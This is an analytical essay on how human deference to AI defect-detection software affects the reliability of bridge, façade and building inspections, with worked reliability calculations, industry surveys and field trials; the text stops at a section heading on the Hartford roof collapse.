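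Lack of knowledge can cause both kinds of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of typing mistakes and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21 per cent of participants handled it correctly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites earlier evidence that less experienced physicians are more likely to change their diagnosis when it conflicts with the software's output. An inspector who can't tell surface staining from corrosion has little basis for questioning the software's label.

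In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who liked AI overlooked more of its errors than sceptics did, but sceptics rejected more correct figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious people. Scepticism might be less of an advantage with software that is usually right.

Because defects are rare, inspectors who search unmarked areas find few of them. In the invented façade example, the detector at the higher threshold leaves 865 patches unmarked, ten of which contain a crack. An inspector who checks them all finds one crack in about every 87 patches. At the lower threshold, the software misses only four cracks, so the inspector finds one in every 191. Inspectors therefore have less reason to keep searching when the software misses fewer cracks, even though the remaining cracks may be just as dangerous. The chocolate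 experiment can't show how strong this effect is, because two-thirds of its moulds were faulty.

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites some studies in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and others in which they relied on it less. One possible reason is that reading the software's output and checking it both take time, so a rushed person may skip either.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with accountability, the task and the interface. Money is a poor substitute for accountability in an experiment. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, and Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants £0.75 for finishing in the top tenth. Neither bonus made a clear difference. People may already have been trying their best, and extra effort can't make up for missing knowledge.

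Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of legal liability might keep radiologists from ruling out a disease that the AI had suggested, so that they only ever raised their estimates. The data didn't fit this explanation, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. But they were reading old cases, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. An engineer who signs a bridge report may be more cautious about dismissing a mark made by the software, and it isn't clear that this caution would extend to places the software left unmarked.

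### Remedies that researchers have tested

Two medical studies found no evidence that having people make their own judgement before they see the software's is an effective remedy. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, researchers required some physicians to do this while supervising diagnostic software that sometimes malfunctioned. These physicians took longer and were no better at detecting the malfunctions. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it, and found no sign that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses.

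These discouraging results may not apply fully to inspection. A physician who judges a case first still doesn't know whether to believe the software when it disagrees. In a visual search, the main problem is that the software's marks stop people from looking elsewhere, and an inspector can avoid this by searching the photograph before seeing the marks. Müller and colleagues didn't test this approach, and even if it worked, it would use up much of the time the software is meant to save. The physician study also suggests that making independent assessments might help people keep their diagnostic skills.

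Another approach is to show when the software is uncertain. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw a probability for each condition and had learned how the AI performed, yet uncertain predictions still made their diagnoses worse. Developers can also have the software give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that withholding uncertain predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, so clinicians missed more conditions that were present. This could be a bad tradeoff for bridge inspection, because a missed fatigue crack can keep growing until the next inspection.

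Explanations have mixed effects. The red boxes in the chocolate experiment were a simple form of explanation, marking the part of the picture that had supposedly led to the AI's verdict. They helped when they were right but did harm when they were wrong. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested written explanations of decisions by search drones. Online participants understood 62.5 per cent of the situation when a drone had decided correctly, but only 23 per cent when it had decided wrongly. Five domain experts also accepted a drone's false report of a person in the scene.

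The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse. But those two percentages compare right decisions with wrong ones, not explained decisions with unexplained ones. They show that people can believe a wrong explanation, but not that they would have done better without it.

Experience of the software's errors may not teach people when to doubt it. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Agarwal and colleagues showed every radiologist 50 examples of the AI's output before the experiment and told them that it used only the X-ray, but the radiologists still treated its predictions as independent of their own reading. However, Beck and colleagues didn't point out the early errors to participants, and Agarwal and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison.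 We therefore can't tell from either experiment whether repeated practice with feedback on the software's particular mistakes would work.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should handle each case, given how the radiologists actually behaved. For most cases, the best choice was a radiologist without the AI or the AI alone, and rarely the two together. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to the two together. The result suggests that an owner may learn more from separate human and software searches than from an inspector who studies the software's marks from the start. Someone would still have to decide what to do when the two searches disagree.

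### From the laboratory to the scaffold

Qualified inspectors probably defer to software less than the students who looked for broken chocolate. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on AI with explanations. Five experiments that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Three that used experts on tasks like their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and four others that used experts on suitable tasks found none. The experiments differed in other ways too, so expertise may not be the whole explanation. Still, it would be a mistake to apply the chocolate experiment's 54 per cent miss rate to bridge inspectors.

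The under-reliance in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is more likely to carry over, because the participants were professionals doing something close to their usual work. Bridge inspectors also have information that the software lacks, such as the last report or the history of repairs, and they often look at the same surface that the software has analysed. They could therefore gain from combining their own information with the software's output, and make the same mistakes in doing so. They probably wouldn't give the software exactly the same weight as the participants did, since inspectors would learn to discount a crack detector that makes many false calls, sometimes with good reason.

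Unlike someone working only from pictures, an inspector on a scaffold can also scrape off paint, tap the concrete or look at a mark from another angle, and so discover that it is a false call. But this helps mainly at the places they visit. If the software's marks determine where the scaffold goes, the inspector will correct many commission errors but may never get close enough to a missed defect to correct the omission.

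## What deference does to the reliability of an inspection

The detection curves for inspectors and software can be used to estimate roughly how many cracks an inspector misses by deferring. If the inspector and the software search independently, together they would miss about 7 per cent of 50-millimetre cracks. An inspector who looks only where the software points would miss at least 19 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions about how the searches combine, because the studies tested inspectors and software separately. How much the difference matters depends on how safe the structure has to be, which engineers express with the reliability index.

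### The reliability index

Loads and strengths both vary, so no design can rule out failure completely. Engineers aim for a very low probability of failure, P_f, and convert it to the reliability index β:

P_f = Φ(−β)

Φ(−β) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than β standard deviations below its average, so a higher β means a safer structure.

In an invented example, a steel tie's strength averages 400 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 30. The strongest pull on it in 50 years averages 210 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 40. If both are normally distributed and independent, the margin (strength minus pull) averages 190 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50. The tie fails if the margin drops below zero, which is 190 / 50 = 3.8 standard deviations below its average. The reliability index β is therefore 3.8, and the probability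 of failure is about 7 in 100,000.

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, use the same value as their central target for a 50-year period, according to *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (Formichi, 2025). Formichi chairs the committee responsible for the standard on the basis of design. National authorities can choose a different target, and the annex on reliability analysis in the standard's current edition, BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), is guidance.

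Designers rarely calculate β themselves, because the code's safety factors already allow for it. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors*, give the formula for the factors on strength in the new concrete code:

γ = exp(0.8 × 3.8 × V) / μ

V measures how uncertain the strength is, and μ is the ratio of the average real strength to the value used in the calculation. The 0.8 is the share of the target assigned to strength rather than load. For the shear strength of concrete without shear reinforcement, V is 0.137 and μ is 1.085, which gives a factor of 1.4. The designer divides the calculated strength by this factor.

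A reliability index is hard to interpret without its time period. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, part of a model code from the international Joint Committee on Structural Safety, gives a one-year target of 4.2 for the most common design situation, which is a failure probability of about 1.3 in 100,000 a year. If each year's risk were independent, the total over 50 years would be about 67 in 100,000, or a reliability index of 3.2. The JCSS target would then be less strict than the Eurocode's, although 4.2 is the higher number.

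Real designs also vary around the target. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 design cases covering different materials, loads and types of failure. The average was between 3.48 and 3.74, depending on which of three permitted rules for combining loads the designer used. Under the rule with the highest average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 8 in 1,000 to 3 in a million. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* found averages generally above the target, but with wide scatter. The calculated values depend on the assumptions, and Köhler and colleagues point out that no one has reported higher failure rates in countries that use the less strict rules.

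### What the target leaves out

These probabilities exclude gross human error, such as a designer leaving out a load or a contractor leaving out reinforcement. Formichi quotes a Eurocode note that states this. JCSS likewise applies its targets to structures as designed, not as built, and relies on quality assurance and supervision to prevent gross errors.

Rare errors can add more risk than the design target allows. If one structure in 1,000 contains an error that gives it a one-in-ten chance of collapsing within 50 years, these errors add 10 failures per 100,000 structures to the 7 that the target allows. The errors add only one failure if checkers catch nine in ten of them, but five if checkers catch half because they rely on software that misses the same errors. The design calculation gives a β of 3.8 in all three cases because it does not account for these errors.

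The Eurocode also assumes that someone will adequately inspect and maintain the structure, as BSI sets out in the standard's opening clauses. An inspector who misses a growing fatigue crack therefore undermines an assumption behind the target, and the design calculation does not show this.

### One crack and two searches

Consider a crack 50 millimetres long in a steel bridge. From the curves described earlier, the chance that an inspector finds it, H, is 0.62, and the chance that the software finds it, S, is 0.81. (The unrounded values are 0.616 and 0.8125, and the results below use these.)

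Suppose first that the inspector searches the steel without seeing the software's marks, and the owner follows up anything that either of them reports. The crack escapes only if both miss it. If their misses are independent:

P = 1 − (1 − H)(1 − S) = 1 − (0.38 × 0.19) = 0.93

Now suppose the inspector looks only where the software points. The inspector can't find a crack that the software has missed, so the chance of detection can't exceed 0.81. Most inspectors would probably fall somewhere in between, which gives a more general formula:

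P = S + (1 − S)(1 − d)H

Here d is the share of cases in which the inspector defers to the software when it has marked nothing. The first term covers the cracks the software finds. The second covers the cracks the software misses but the inspector looks for anyway and finds. The table uses assumed values of d because the experiments on reliance described earlier don't provide any for bridge inspectors.

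| Share of cases in which the inspector defers (assumed) | Chance of finding a 50 mm crack | Cracks missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 72 |
| 25% | 90% | 101 |
| 50% | 87% | 130 |
| 75% | 84% | 159 |
| 100% | 81% | 187 |

The detection rate falls by only 12 percentage points from top to bottom, but the number of missed cracks rises by a factor of 2.6. This factor equals 1 / (1 − H), so deferring increases missed cracks by a larger factor when the inspector is better.

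Even an inspector who fully deferred to the software would miss fewer cracks than one without it, who would miss 384 in 1,000. That is true only because the software's chance of finding a crack (S) is higher than the unaided inspector's (H) in this example. If a drone photographs the steel at half a pixel per millimetre, the software's chance of finding the same crack drops to 0.32. An inspector who fully deferred would then find about half as many cracks as one who had never used the software. With such poor images, an inspector who defers in more than about 30 per cent of cases finds fewer cracks than one without the software.

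The formula makes several other assumptions:

- The inspector accepts every correct flag. If the inspector accepts only a share a of them, the first term becomes aS. An inspector who ignores unmarked steel and wrongly dismisses one correct flag in four would find 61 per cent of the cracks, no better than without software.
- An inspector who doesn't defer searches as thoroughly as one working alone. The chocolate experiment casts doubt on this, because people who saw a misplaced box spent less time searching elsewhere.
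- The inspector is no more likely to defer when a crack is hard to see than when it is obvious.
- The curve values apply to the bridge in question. The inspector's value comes from examining steel at arm's length, so it may be too high for someone looking at photographs.

The figure for the inspector is also an average. The best inspector in the Purdue trial found 60 of the 70 cracks (86 per cent) and the worst found 22 (31 per cent). If those rates held for this crack, the software and an inspector searching independently would find it 97 per cent of the time with the best inspector and 87 per cent with the worst. If the inspector deferred fully to the software, both figures would fall to 81 per cent, which is lower than the best inspector's rate without software but far higher than the worst inspector's.

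### When inspector and software miss the same cracks

The 93 per cent figure holds only if the inspector is as likely to find a crack the software missed as any other crack. In practice, dirt, poor light or an awkward position could hide the same crack from both.

A simple way to include this is to assume that a share h of all cracks is invisible to both the inspector and the software. The two search independently for the other cracks, at rates high enough to keep their overall averages at H and S. The chance that at least one of them finds a given crack is then:

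P = S + H − SH / (1 − h)

If no cracks are hidden from both the software and the inspector (h = 0), the two together again find 93 per cent of cracks. This falls to 90 per cent when 5 per cent of cracks are hidden from both, 87 per cent when 10 per cent are, and 84 per cent when 15 per cent are. Once h reaches about 19 per cent, the inspector can't see any of the cracks the software misses, so the second search finds no more cracks.

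These detection rates are almost the same as those in the table for deference of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, so an owner who measured only the combined detection rate couldn't tell whether the inspector had stopped looking or had looked and seen nothing. The difference matters because more time or a stricter instruction may help an inspector who defers, but finding cracks that neither the inspector nor the tool can see requires another method, such as ultrasound or magnetic testing.

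The two problems can also occur together. If 10 per cent of cracks are hidden from both the software and the inspector, and the inspector defers half the time, the detection rate is 84 per cent. The inspector adds only 3 percentage points to what the software finds alone, compared with 12 in the ideal case.

The evidence gives no reliable value for h. All 30 Purdue inspectors missed the same three cracks out of 70, or about 4 per cent, but nobody tested whether software would have found them. The test by Kompanets and colleagues doesn't give a value either, because inspectors had already found every crack in it. To estimate h, a trial would have to record which cracks the inspector and the software each found without seeing the other's results.

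Repeated inspections raise the same problem. If software has a 19 per cent chance of missing a crack and each inspection is independent, it will miss the crack twice in a row less than 4 per cent of the time. But unchanged software will normally miss the crack again if it gets an almost identical photograph. The second inspection helps only if the crack has grown or something else has changed, such as the lighting or the camera angle.

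### How much a clean report proves

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a detail is cracked even though an inspection found nothing. If q is the chance of a crack before the inspection and m is the chance of missing it, the chance afterwards is:

q′ = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

The formula assumes that sound steel always gets a clean report in the end, because someone checks and dismisses any false calls.

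If 10 per cent of a bridge's welded details have a 50-millimetre crack, then 1,000 of every 10,000 details are cracked and 9,000 are sound. When the inspector and the AI tool search independently, both miss 72 of the cracks, so 9,072 details get a clean report and 0.8 per cent of those are cracked. An inspector who fully defers to the tool misses 187 cracks, so 2.0 per cent of the 9,187 details reported clean are cracked. For an inspector working without the tool, the figure would be about 4 per cent, as in the earlier example.

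A bridge has many details, so a 2 per cent chance of a crack in each can mean a much higher chance of a crack somewhere on the bridge. If 50 details all get clean reports, and a crack in one does not change the chance of a crack in another, the chance that at least one is cracked is 33 per cent after independent searches and 64 per cent after full deference.

Engineers can use these results to update a structure's reliability index, β. The draft European standard on existing structures, SIST's *Eurocode* (2025), covers condition surveys and updating the assessment with new data. The table below updates β for the invented steel tie, starting from a 10 per cent chance that it has the crack. One column is for a crack that lowers the tie's average strength by 10 per cent, which reduces β from 3.8 to 3.0 for a cracked tie. The other is for a crack that lowers the strength by 30 per cent, which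 reduces β to 1.4. The values in the table average over the chance that the tie is cracked or sound.

| Evidence about the tie | Chance that it is cracked | β if a crack costs 10% of strength | β if a crack costs 30% of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 10% | 3.54 | 2.40 |
| Clean report, inspector alone | 4.1% | 3.66 | 2.71 |
| Clean report, full deference | 2.0% | 3.72 | 2.93 |
| Clean report, independent searches | 0.8% | 3.77 | 3.19 |

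If the crack reduces the tie's strength by 10 per cent, deference hardly matters. It lowers the reliability index by 0.05, far less than the variation that Köhler and colleagues found between designs that all follow the code. If the crack reduces the strength by 30 per cent, the tie's probability of failure is about 172 in 100,000 after full deference and 71 in 100,000 after independent searches. Both are well above the Eurocode target of 7 in 100,000, partly because the assumed 10 per cent chance of a crack is pessimistic.

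The calculation also treats the crack as fixed in size and assumes that nobody finds it in the next 50 years. Fatigue cracks grow, which weakens the tie further but makes the crack easier to find. An engineer assessing a real bridge would have to model both effects. JCSS adds that the target for an existing structure should usually be lower than for a new one, because strengthening it costs more than adding steel at the design stage.

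### The review load

Inspectors are tempted to defer to the software because most of the images they could check show nothing wrong. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 photographs of a steel bridge, and 1 per cent of them show a crack, one crack each. Suppose also that the software performs as Kompanets and colleagues measured at their chosen threshold, flagging 90 per cent of cracks and making false calls in 20 per cent of images, and that the 20 per cent rate also applies to photographs of sound steel.

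| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a crack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Photographs without a crack | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,070 | 7,930 | 10,000 |

Only one in 23 flagged photographs shows a crack. At an assumed 30 seconds each, the inspector needs about 17 hours to review all 2,070 flagged photographs, compared with 83 hours to study every photograph taken. The inspector still spends more than two working days looking mostly at false calls.

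Studying the unflagged photographs as well would take another 66 hours. They contain ten cracks, and the inspector would find about six of them if the 62 per cent detection rate applied. That is nearly 11 hours of work for each extra crack, compared with less than 12 minutes for each crack among the flagged photographs. An employer paying by the hour or a tired inspector would have an obvious reason to stop after the flagged ones.

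If the inspector has only eight hours, they can study 960 of the 2,070 flagged photographs at the same pace. If they take the photographs in random order, those 960 would include about 42 of the 90 flagged cracks, so the inspection would find about 42 per cent of all the cracks in the photographs even though the software had flagged 90 per cent. Starting with the highest scores should help, provided that real cracks tend to score higher than false calls. The inspector could also look at all 2,070 for 14 seconds each, but would probably dismiss more real cracks.

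The owner could reduce the inspector's load by raising the threshold. If this cut false calls from 20 to 5 per cent of the sound photographs, and the software still flagged 90 of the 100 cracks, the inspector would have 585 photographs to review, which would take about five hours. But with a higher threshold, the software would normally miss more cracks too. If it flagged only 80, an inspector who deferred to it would miss the other 20.

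## How the tools are used in inspection and on building sites

Trade surveys suggest that about half to two-thirds of construction firms now use AI, but mainly for office work or in small trials. None of the surveys measures its use in inspections. Inspectors use it on façades in Singapore, and some have tried it on American bridges. Accounts of this work describe what the software found and whether people liked using it, but rarely what it missed.

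### Why the surveys disagree

The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, surveys American construction firms every year with the software company Sage. AGC of America's *Dampened Expectations* (2026), which covers the survey of 951 respondents in November and December 2025, reports that 61 per cent of firms use AI or plan to invest more in it, up from 44 per cent a year earlier.

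This figure includes firms that only plan to invest, so the share already using AI cannot be higher. It is probably at least 45 per cent, the share using AI for office and administrative work, the most common use. Firms also used it for estimating costs (23 per cent), design or planning before construction (20 per cent), and recruitment, training and other personnel work (16 per cent). These groups overlap.

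The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) found much less use in early 2025. Its *Artificial intelligence in construction report* (Sawhney and Pitman, 2025) analyses more than 2,200 responses from professionals worldwide, 48 per cent of them in the UK. About 45 per cent said their organisation did not use AI in construction projects, and 34 per cent were running early pilots. Just under 12 per cent used it regularly for specific tasks, 1.5 per cent used it across several processes, and fewer than 1 per cent had fully embedded it in the organisation.

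The two surveys used different questions. A contractor that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements counts as a user in the American survey, but could truthfully tell RICS that it uses no AI in its projects. The American survey also took place about nine months later, at a time when AI use was changing quickly. When RICS repeated its survey in early 2026, the share reporting no use had fallen by more than a third. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) puts early pilots at 39 per cent, regular use at 19 per cent and wider use at about 4 per cent.

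Other surveys give different figures because they covered different groups. The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA, 2025) surveyed its members and reports that 59 per cent of architects' practices use AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reports a much lower figure from a global survey by Bluebeam, which sells software to the industry.

| Survey | Who answered | What counts | Share |
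|---|---|---|---|
| Sawhney and Pitman, early 2025 | More than 2,200 professionals worldwide | Any use in construction projects, including pilots | About 48% |
| Storey and colleagues, early 2026 | 1,883 construction professionals worldwide | Any use in construction projects, including pilots | About 62% |
| AGC of America, late 2025 | 951 respondents from American construction firms | Use of AI or plans to invest more in it | 61% |
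| RIBA, 2025 | Members of a British architects' institute | Use by the practice | 59% |
| ASCE, reporting Bluebeam's survey | 1,000 professionals in design and construction | Use in operations | 27% |

The RICS totals also depend on how much weight the UK gets. The UK supplied nearly half of the 2025 responses and was the most cautious region, while the 2026 report weights five world regions equally. Some respondents may use AI without knowing it. In 2025, 7 per cent were unsure whether they used it, and Sawhney and Pitman suggest this may be because software contains AI features that aren't clearly labelled. An engineer who doesn't know that a program uses AI has no particular reason to check its output for the mistakes AI makes.

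These figures suggest that safety is a low priority, though they can't be used to estimate how many bridges or façades AI helps to inspect. In the 2025 RICS survey, only 21 per cent of respondents thought AI could be highly significant for safety management, tying it with sustainability for last place among ten areas. Safety management was again among the lowest in 2026. Storey and colleagues think one reason is that safety-critical work needs integrated data, real-time supervision and clear accountability, which are often missing.

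One respondent to the 2026 survey also worried that newly qualified colleagues were already using AI and "blindly trusting it". One comment can't show how common this is, but newly qualified staff have the least experience to judge the output.

### Cameras on building sites

AGC of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) lists safer workers among the benefits American contractors most often expect from AI and robotics. Cameras that detect hazards are an obvious way to pursue this, but the survey measures only what contractors expect and has no data on whether injuries fell.

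Some hazards are harder to detect on camera than others. A helmet is a visible object with a familiar shape, although scaffolding, dust or distance can obscure it. To tell whether somebody is too close to an excavator, the software must also estimate distances on the ground from a flat image, and moving the camera can cause errors in that estimate. An open edge is harder still because the software must detect that a guardrail is missing, and the edges move as the building grows.

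A detector that works well on one site may do worse on another with different lighting, clothing or machinery, as crack detectors do on unfamiliar surfaces. To check this before relying on the alerts, a contractor could have staff walk past each camera at known times, with and without helmets, and count how often the software responds correctly. They could test the other hazards with a parked machine and a dummy, or by removing a guardrail in a closed area.

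Even an accurate camera may not prevent injuries. If alerts fall by half after a month, workers may have become more careful, but they may also have learned where the cameras point, or a manager may have raised the alert threshold to reduce false alarms. To find out whether the cameras make people safer, researchers would have to compare injuries on similar sites with and without them.

Such a study would need to be large. If three in every 100 workers are injured each year and cameras prevent a fifth of these injuries, a site with 200 workers would average 6 injuries a year without cameras and 4.8 with them, a difference that chance could easily hide. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need nearly 12,000 workers in each group for a year. They would need even more if injuries clustered on badly run sites. A smaller study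 could measure how long workers spend in dangerous positions, if people check the video independently of the alerts.

### Headsets for bridge inspectors

Researchers at Virginia Tech have tested augmented reality headsets with working bridge inspectors in Virginia and New Mexico. The headset photographs a crack and sends the picture to a nearby laptop. Software on the laptop traces the crack, and the headset displays the outline over the inspector's view of the concrete. The inspector can then record the crack's size and find the same place again at the next inspection.

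In *Supplemental Data Collection and Processing for Bridge Safety Inspections Utilizing Mixed Reality* (2025), Sarlo, Smith and colleagues first compared five ways of measuring cracks. Twenty students used each method to measure the same five cracked areas on concrete beams, recording each area's length and height and the width of its widest crack. The ordinary method used a folding ruler and a crack comparator (a card or gauge with lines of known width). The table compares the four headset methods with the ordinary one.

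| Headset method | Workload | Time | Error in area | Extra error in crack width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person marks the crack without AI | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | About 5 mm |
| AI marks the crack, person corrects it | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | About 5 mm |
| Person marks the crack, AI adjusts the marks | Lower | Faster | No clear difference | About 20 mm |
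| AI does all the measuring | Lower | Faster | Larger | About 20 mm |

When the AI did all the measuring, it underestimated the cracked area by an average of about 0.23 square metres. The headset methods also underestimated crack width, which could make a damaged beam seem sounder than it is. The width errors are larger than they would be on most bridges, because some test cracks were up to 76 millimetres wide. The software could trace hairline cracks half a millimetre wide from close up but had trouble with cracks wider than about 13 millimetres.

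Sarlo and colleagues favour a hybrid method in which the inspector corrects the AI's marks. Their results support this for measuring the cracked area, where people who could correct the marks were about as accurate as with a ruler, but correcting them took about as long as using the ruler. The methods that saved time had the software measure crack width, and they had the largest width errors.

Students may also respond to the headset differently from inspectors. Two working inspectors tried the ruler and the first two headset methods. They found the work more demanding as automation increased, and on average took longer with the headset than with the ruler. They said the AI was accurate when it worked but often failed to detect a crack. Two people are too few to generalize from, and both had years of practice with the ruler.

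Three other inspectors then tried an improved version on a concrete bridge in Roanoke, Virginia. Only one section had cracks within arm's reach, and it was so dark that they needed a flashlight. The AI could trace only the part of the crack that the flashlight lit. The inspectors liked having their hands free and found the menus easy to use. Recording a crack took each of them two to three minutes. They measured its width with a physical comparator because the earlier test had shown that the headset was less accurate.

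The headset also recommended a condition rating based on the measurements, though the inspector had to make the final choice. The trial didn't measure how often inspectors would accept a wrong recommendation. Researchers could test for this deference by entering a few wrong measurements beforehand.

The Virginia Tech researchers also took a headset to a bridge near Socorro, New Mexico, where five of the state's inspectors tried it in August 2024 and three of them tried it again in February 2025. Gabbard and Sarlo conclude in *Bridge Inspection Using Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* that crack measurement had low usability as a fully automated tool. Light, background texture and the way inspectors took photographs affected its accuracy in ways the laboratory tests had not revealed.

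Some users had expected the AI to scan the whole bridge and highlight every defect as they walked. The researchers showed them that graffiti and loose concrete could cause many false calls when the AI searched without guidance. The researchers therefore had the inspector select the area to measure. This should reduce false calls, but the AI can't find a crack outside the selected area.

The second version could measure cracks from one to two metres away, which inspectors thought would help in hard-to-reach places. At arm's length, the headset had needed more steps than a ruler and was no more accurate. Gabbard and Sarlo could not tell whether their system saved time overall, because the inspectors hadn't practised with it enough for a fair comparison. They also guided the inspectors to particular cracks, so their trial, like the one in Virginia, can't show whether a headset helps people find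 more cracks or makes them overlook some.

A group of American states is funding similar work on steel bridges. *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from California's transportation department, Caltrans, describes software for headsets, tablets and drones that was still in development in May 2026 and is due in September 2027. Finding fatigue cracks from a distance could reduce the need for lane closures and special inspection trucks and make the work safer for inspectors and drivers. But Caltrans notes that federal rules would have to change first, because inspectors must still examine the most critical steel members from within arm's length.

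### Façade inspections in Singapore

In Singapore, AI is already part of commercial façade inspection. Lee Hon Leong, an engineer at Lee Consultants, told CNA that a drone can take thousands of photographs in one inspection and that AI identifies more than 90 per cent of defects. Façade inspectors then examine the flagged places by hand.

His figure may be right, but CNA doesn't explain how it was measured. Calculating the share of defects found requires knowing how many there were in total. Hands-on checks of flagged places can't provide that total. They show which flags were real defects and may reveal missed defects nearby, but not defects on parts of the wall that nobody examined.

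The regulator partly addresses this by requiring the responsible engineer to review every drone photograph, but CNA describes physical checks directly after the flagged defects and doesn't mention the review. The engineer also needs enough time for it. Samsami argues that organisations should state how much output their reviewers can check, as a number that an auditor can compare with the amount they receive.

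Singapore's inspection statistics also record only the defects that inspectors found, so a building with a defect that everyone missed counts as one without it. The statistics cover structural inspections, which are separate from façade inspections. From 2023 to 2025, engineers inspected more than 7,000 buildings a year and found structural defects in more than 600 of them. About 91 per cent of the buildings had no defects or only minor ones.

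### How to estimate what was missed

Seattle's trial of plan-review software, described earlier, used a better way to collect evidence. In the trial's second part, officials reviewed every application themselves before looking at the software's results, so the city could count the items that the software passed but an official rejected. The city could not have counted these items if officials had checked only what the software flagged.

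In a façade inspection, the engineer could search a random sample of the unmarked photographs. Take the earlier example of 6,000 photographs, of which the AI marks 240. Suppose hands-on checks confirm a defect in 90 of the marked photographs, and the engineer finds nothing in 300 of the 5,760 unmarked ones. If M unmarked photographs show a defect, the chance that none of them is in the sample is about:

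(1 − 300 / 5,760)^M

This chance falls to 5 per cent when M is 56, so the clean sample is still consistent with as many as 56 missed defects, counting one per photograph. The AI would then have found only 90 of 146 defects, or 62 per cent. To support a claim of 90 per cent with the same confidence, the engineer would need to check about 1,400 unmarked photographs, nearly a quarter of them, and find no defects. Even this assumes that the engineer detects every defect in the sample, which the trials of human inspectors make doubtful.

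Two independent searches of the same structure can also give an estimate of how many defects both missed. Suppose an inspector finds 60 defects without seeing the AI's marks, the AI finds 80, and 50 are on both lists. The AI found 50 of the inspector's 60 defects, or five in six. If it found the same share of all the defects, there are 96 in total (80 divided by five-sixths). The two lists together contain 90, so about six defects are probably on neither list.

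This estimate is too low if the same defects are hard for both the inspector and the AI to see, and it can't include defects that don't show on the surface. It also depends on the inspector finishing a list before seeing the AI's marks. If a firm keeps only the final combined list, nobody can later work out how many defects each search missed.

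## What failure investigations show about trusted software and missed defects

Inspection records rarely show what software missed, but after a collapse investigators have to work out what went wrong. General web searches up to early October 2026 turn up no inquiry that traced a collapse, injury or near miss to AI used in inspection or design. But engineers have trusted older software too much, and inspectors have missed large cracks when no software was involved. In three of the four cases below, someone had measured, seen or filmed a warning sign well before the failure became known.

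### No known AI failure so far

Major collapses are rare, so engineers also learn from smaller mistakes. Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) supports a scheme called Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS). According to IStructE's *CROSS 5 key elements structural safety reporting*, the scheme uses techniques that NASA developed for aviation. People can report collapses, near misses and safety concerns, and CROSS keeps their names, firms and projects secret.

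The CROSS scheme has published more than 1,000 reports in over twenty years. IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS* lists communication failures, poor quality assurance and checking, too little investment in maintenance, and gaps in competence as recurring problems. IStructE's *CROSS at 20* links to a September 2026 report about a worked example in published guidance on crane bases. The example may count on extra shear strength where it shouldn't. An engineer copying the example, or a language model retrieving the guidance, could repeat the mistake.

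General web searches don't cover everything in CROSS's database, so one of its reports may mention AI. But even a complete search that found nothing would be weak evidence that AI tools are safe. The Eurocode target of 7 failures per 100,000 structures in 50 years is an average of 1.4 failures per million structures per year. At that rate, if engineers had used AI to design 10,000 structures that had each stood for two years, the expected number of failures would be about 0.03. If AI had made failure ten times as likely, the expected number would be 0.28, and there would still be a 76 per cent chance of no failures.

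Investigations also take years. Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Florida, collapsed in June 2021, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its technical findings five years later. NIST (2026) concludes that two connections between columns and the pool deck failed about three weeks before the building fell. Carrier Management (2026) reports that investigators blamed a design that didn't meet building codes, together with alterations over the building's 40 years.

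New York City is still investigating a structural failure at the former Pfizer headquarters in Manhattan. The project's engineer alleges that some of the required reinforcing steel was never installed (Gottlieb, 2026, *Structural Engineer Claims Reinforcement Was Never Installed on Troubled NYC Tower*).

Investigators might not notice that AI had played a part, because a report from an inspector who deferred to software looks like any other.

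### Four earlier cases

| Structure | What happened | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|
| Hartford Civic Center roof, 1978 | Collapsed hours after a basketball game | Engineers trusted a wrong model |
| Sleipner A platform, 1991 | Concrete base sank in a fjord | An inaccurate analysis understated the shear |
| Florida International University bridge, 2018 | Collapsed onto a road and killed six people | Engineers designed for the lower of several model results |
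| Interstate 40 bridge, Memphis, 2021 | Closed for almost three months | None known |

### The Hartford roof

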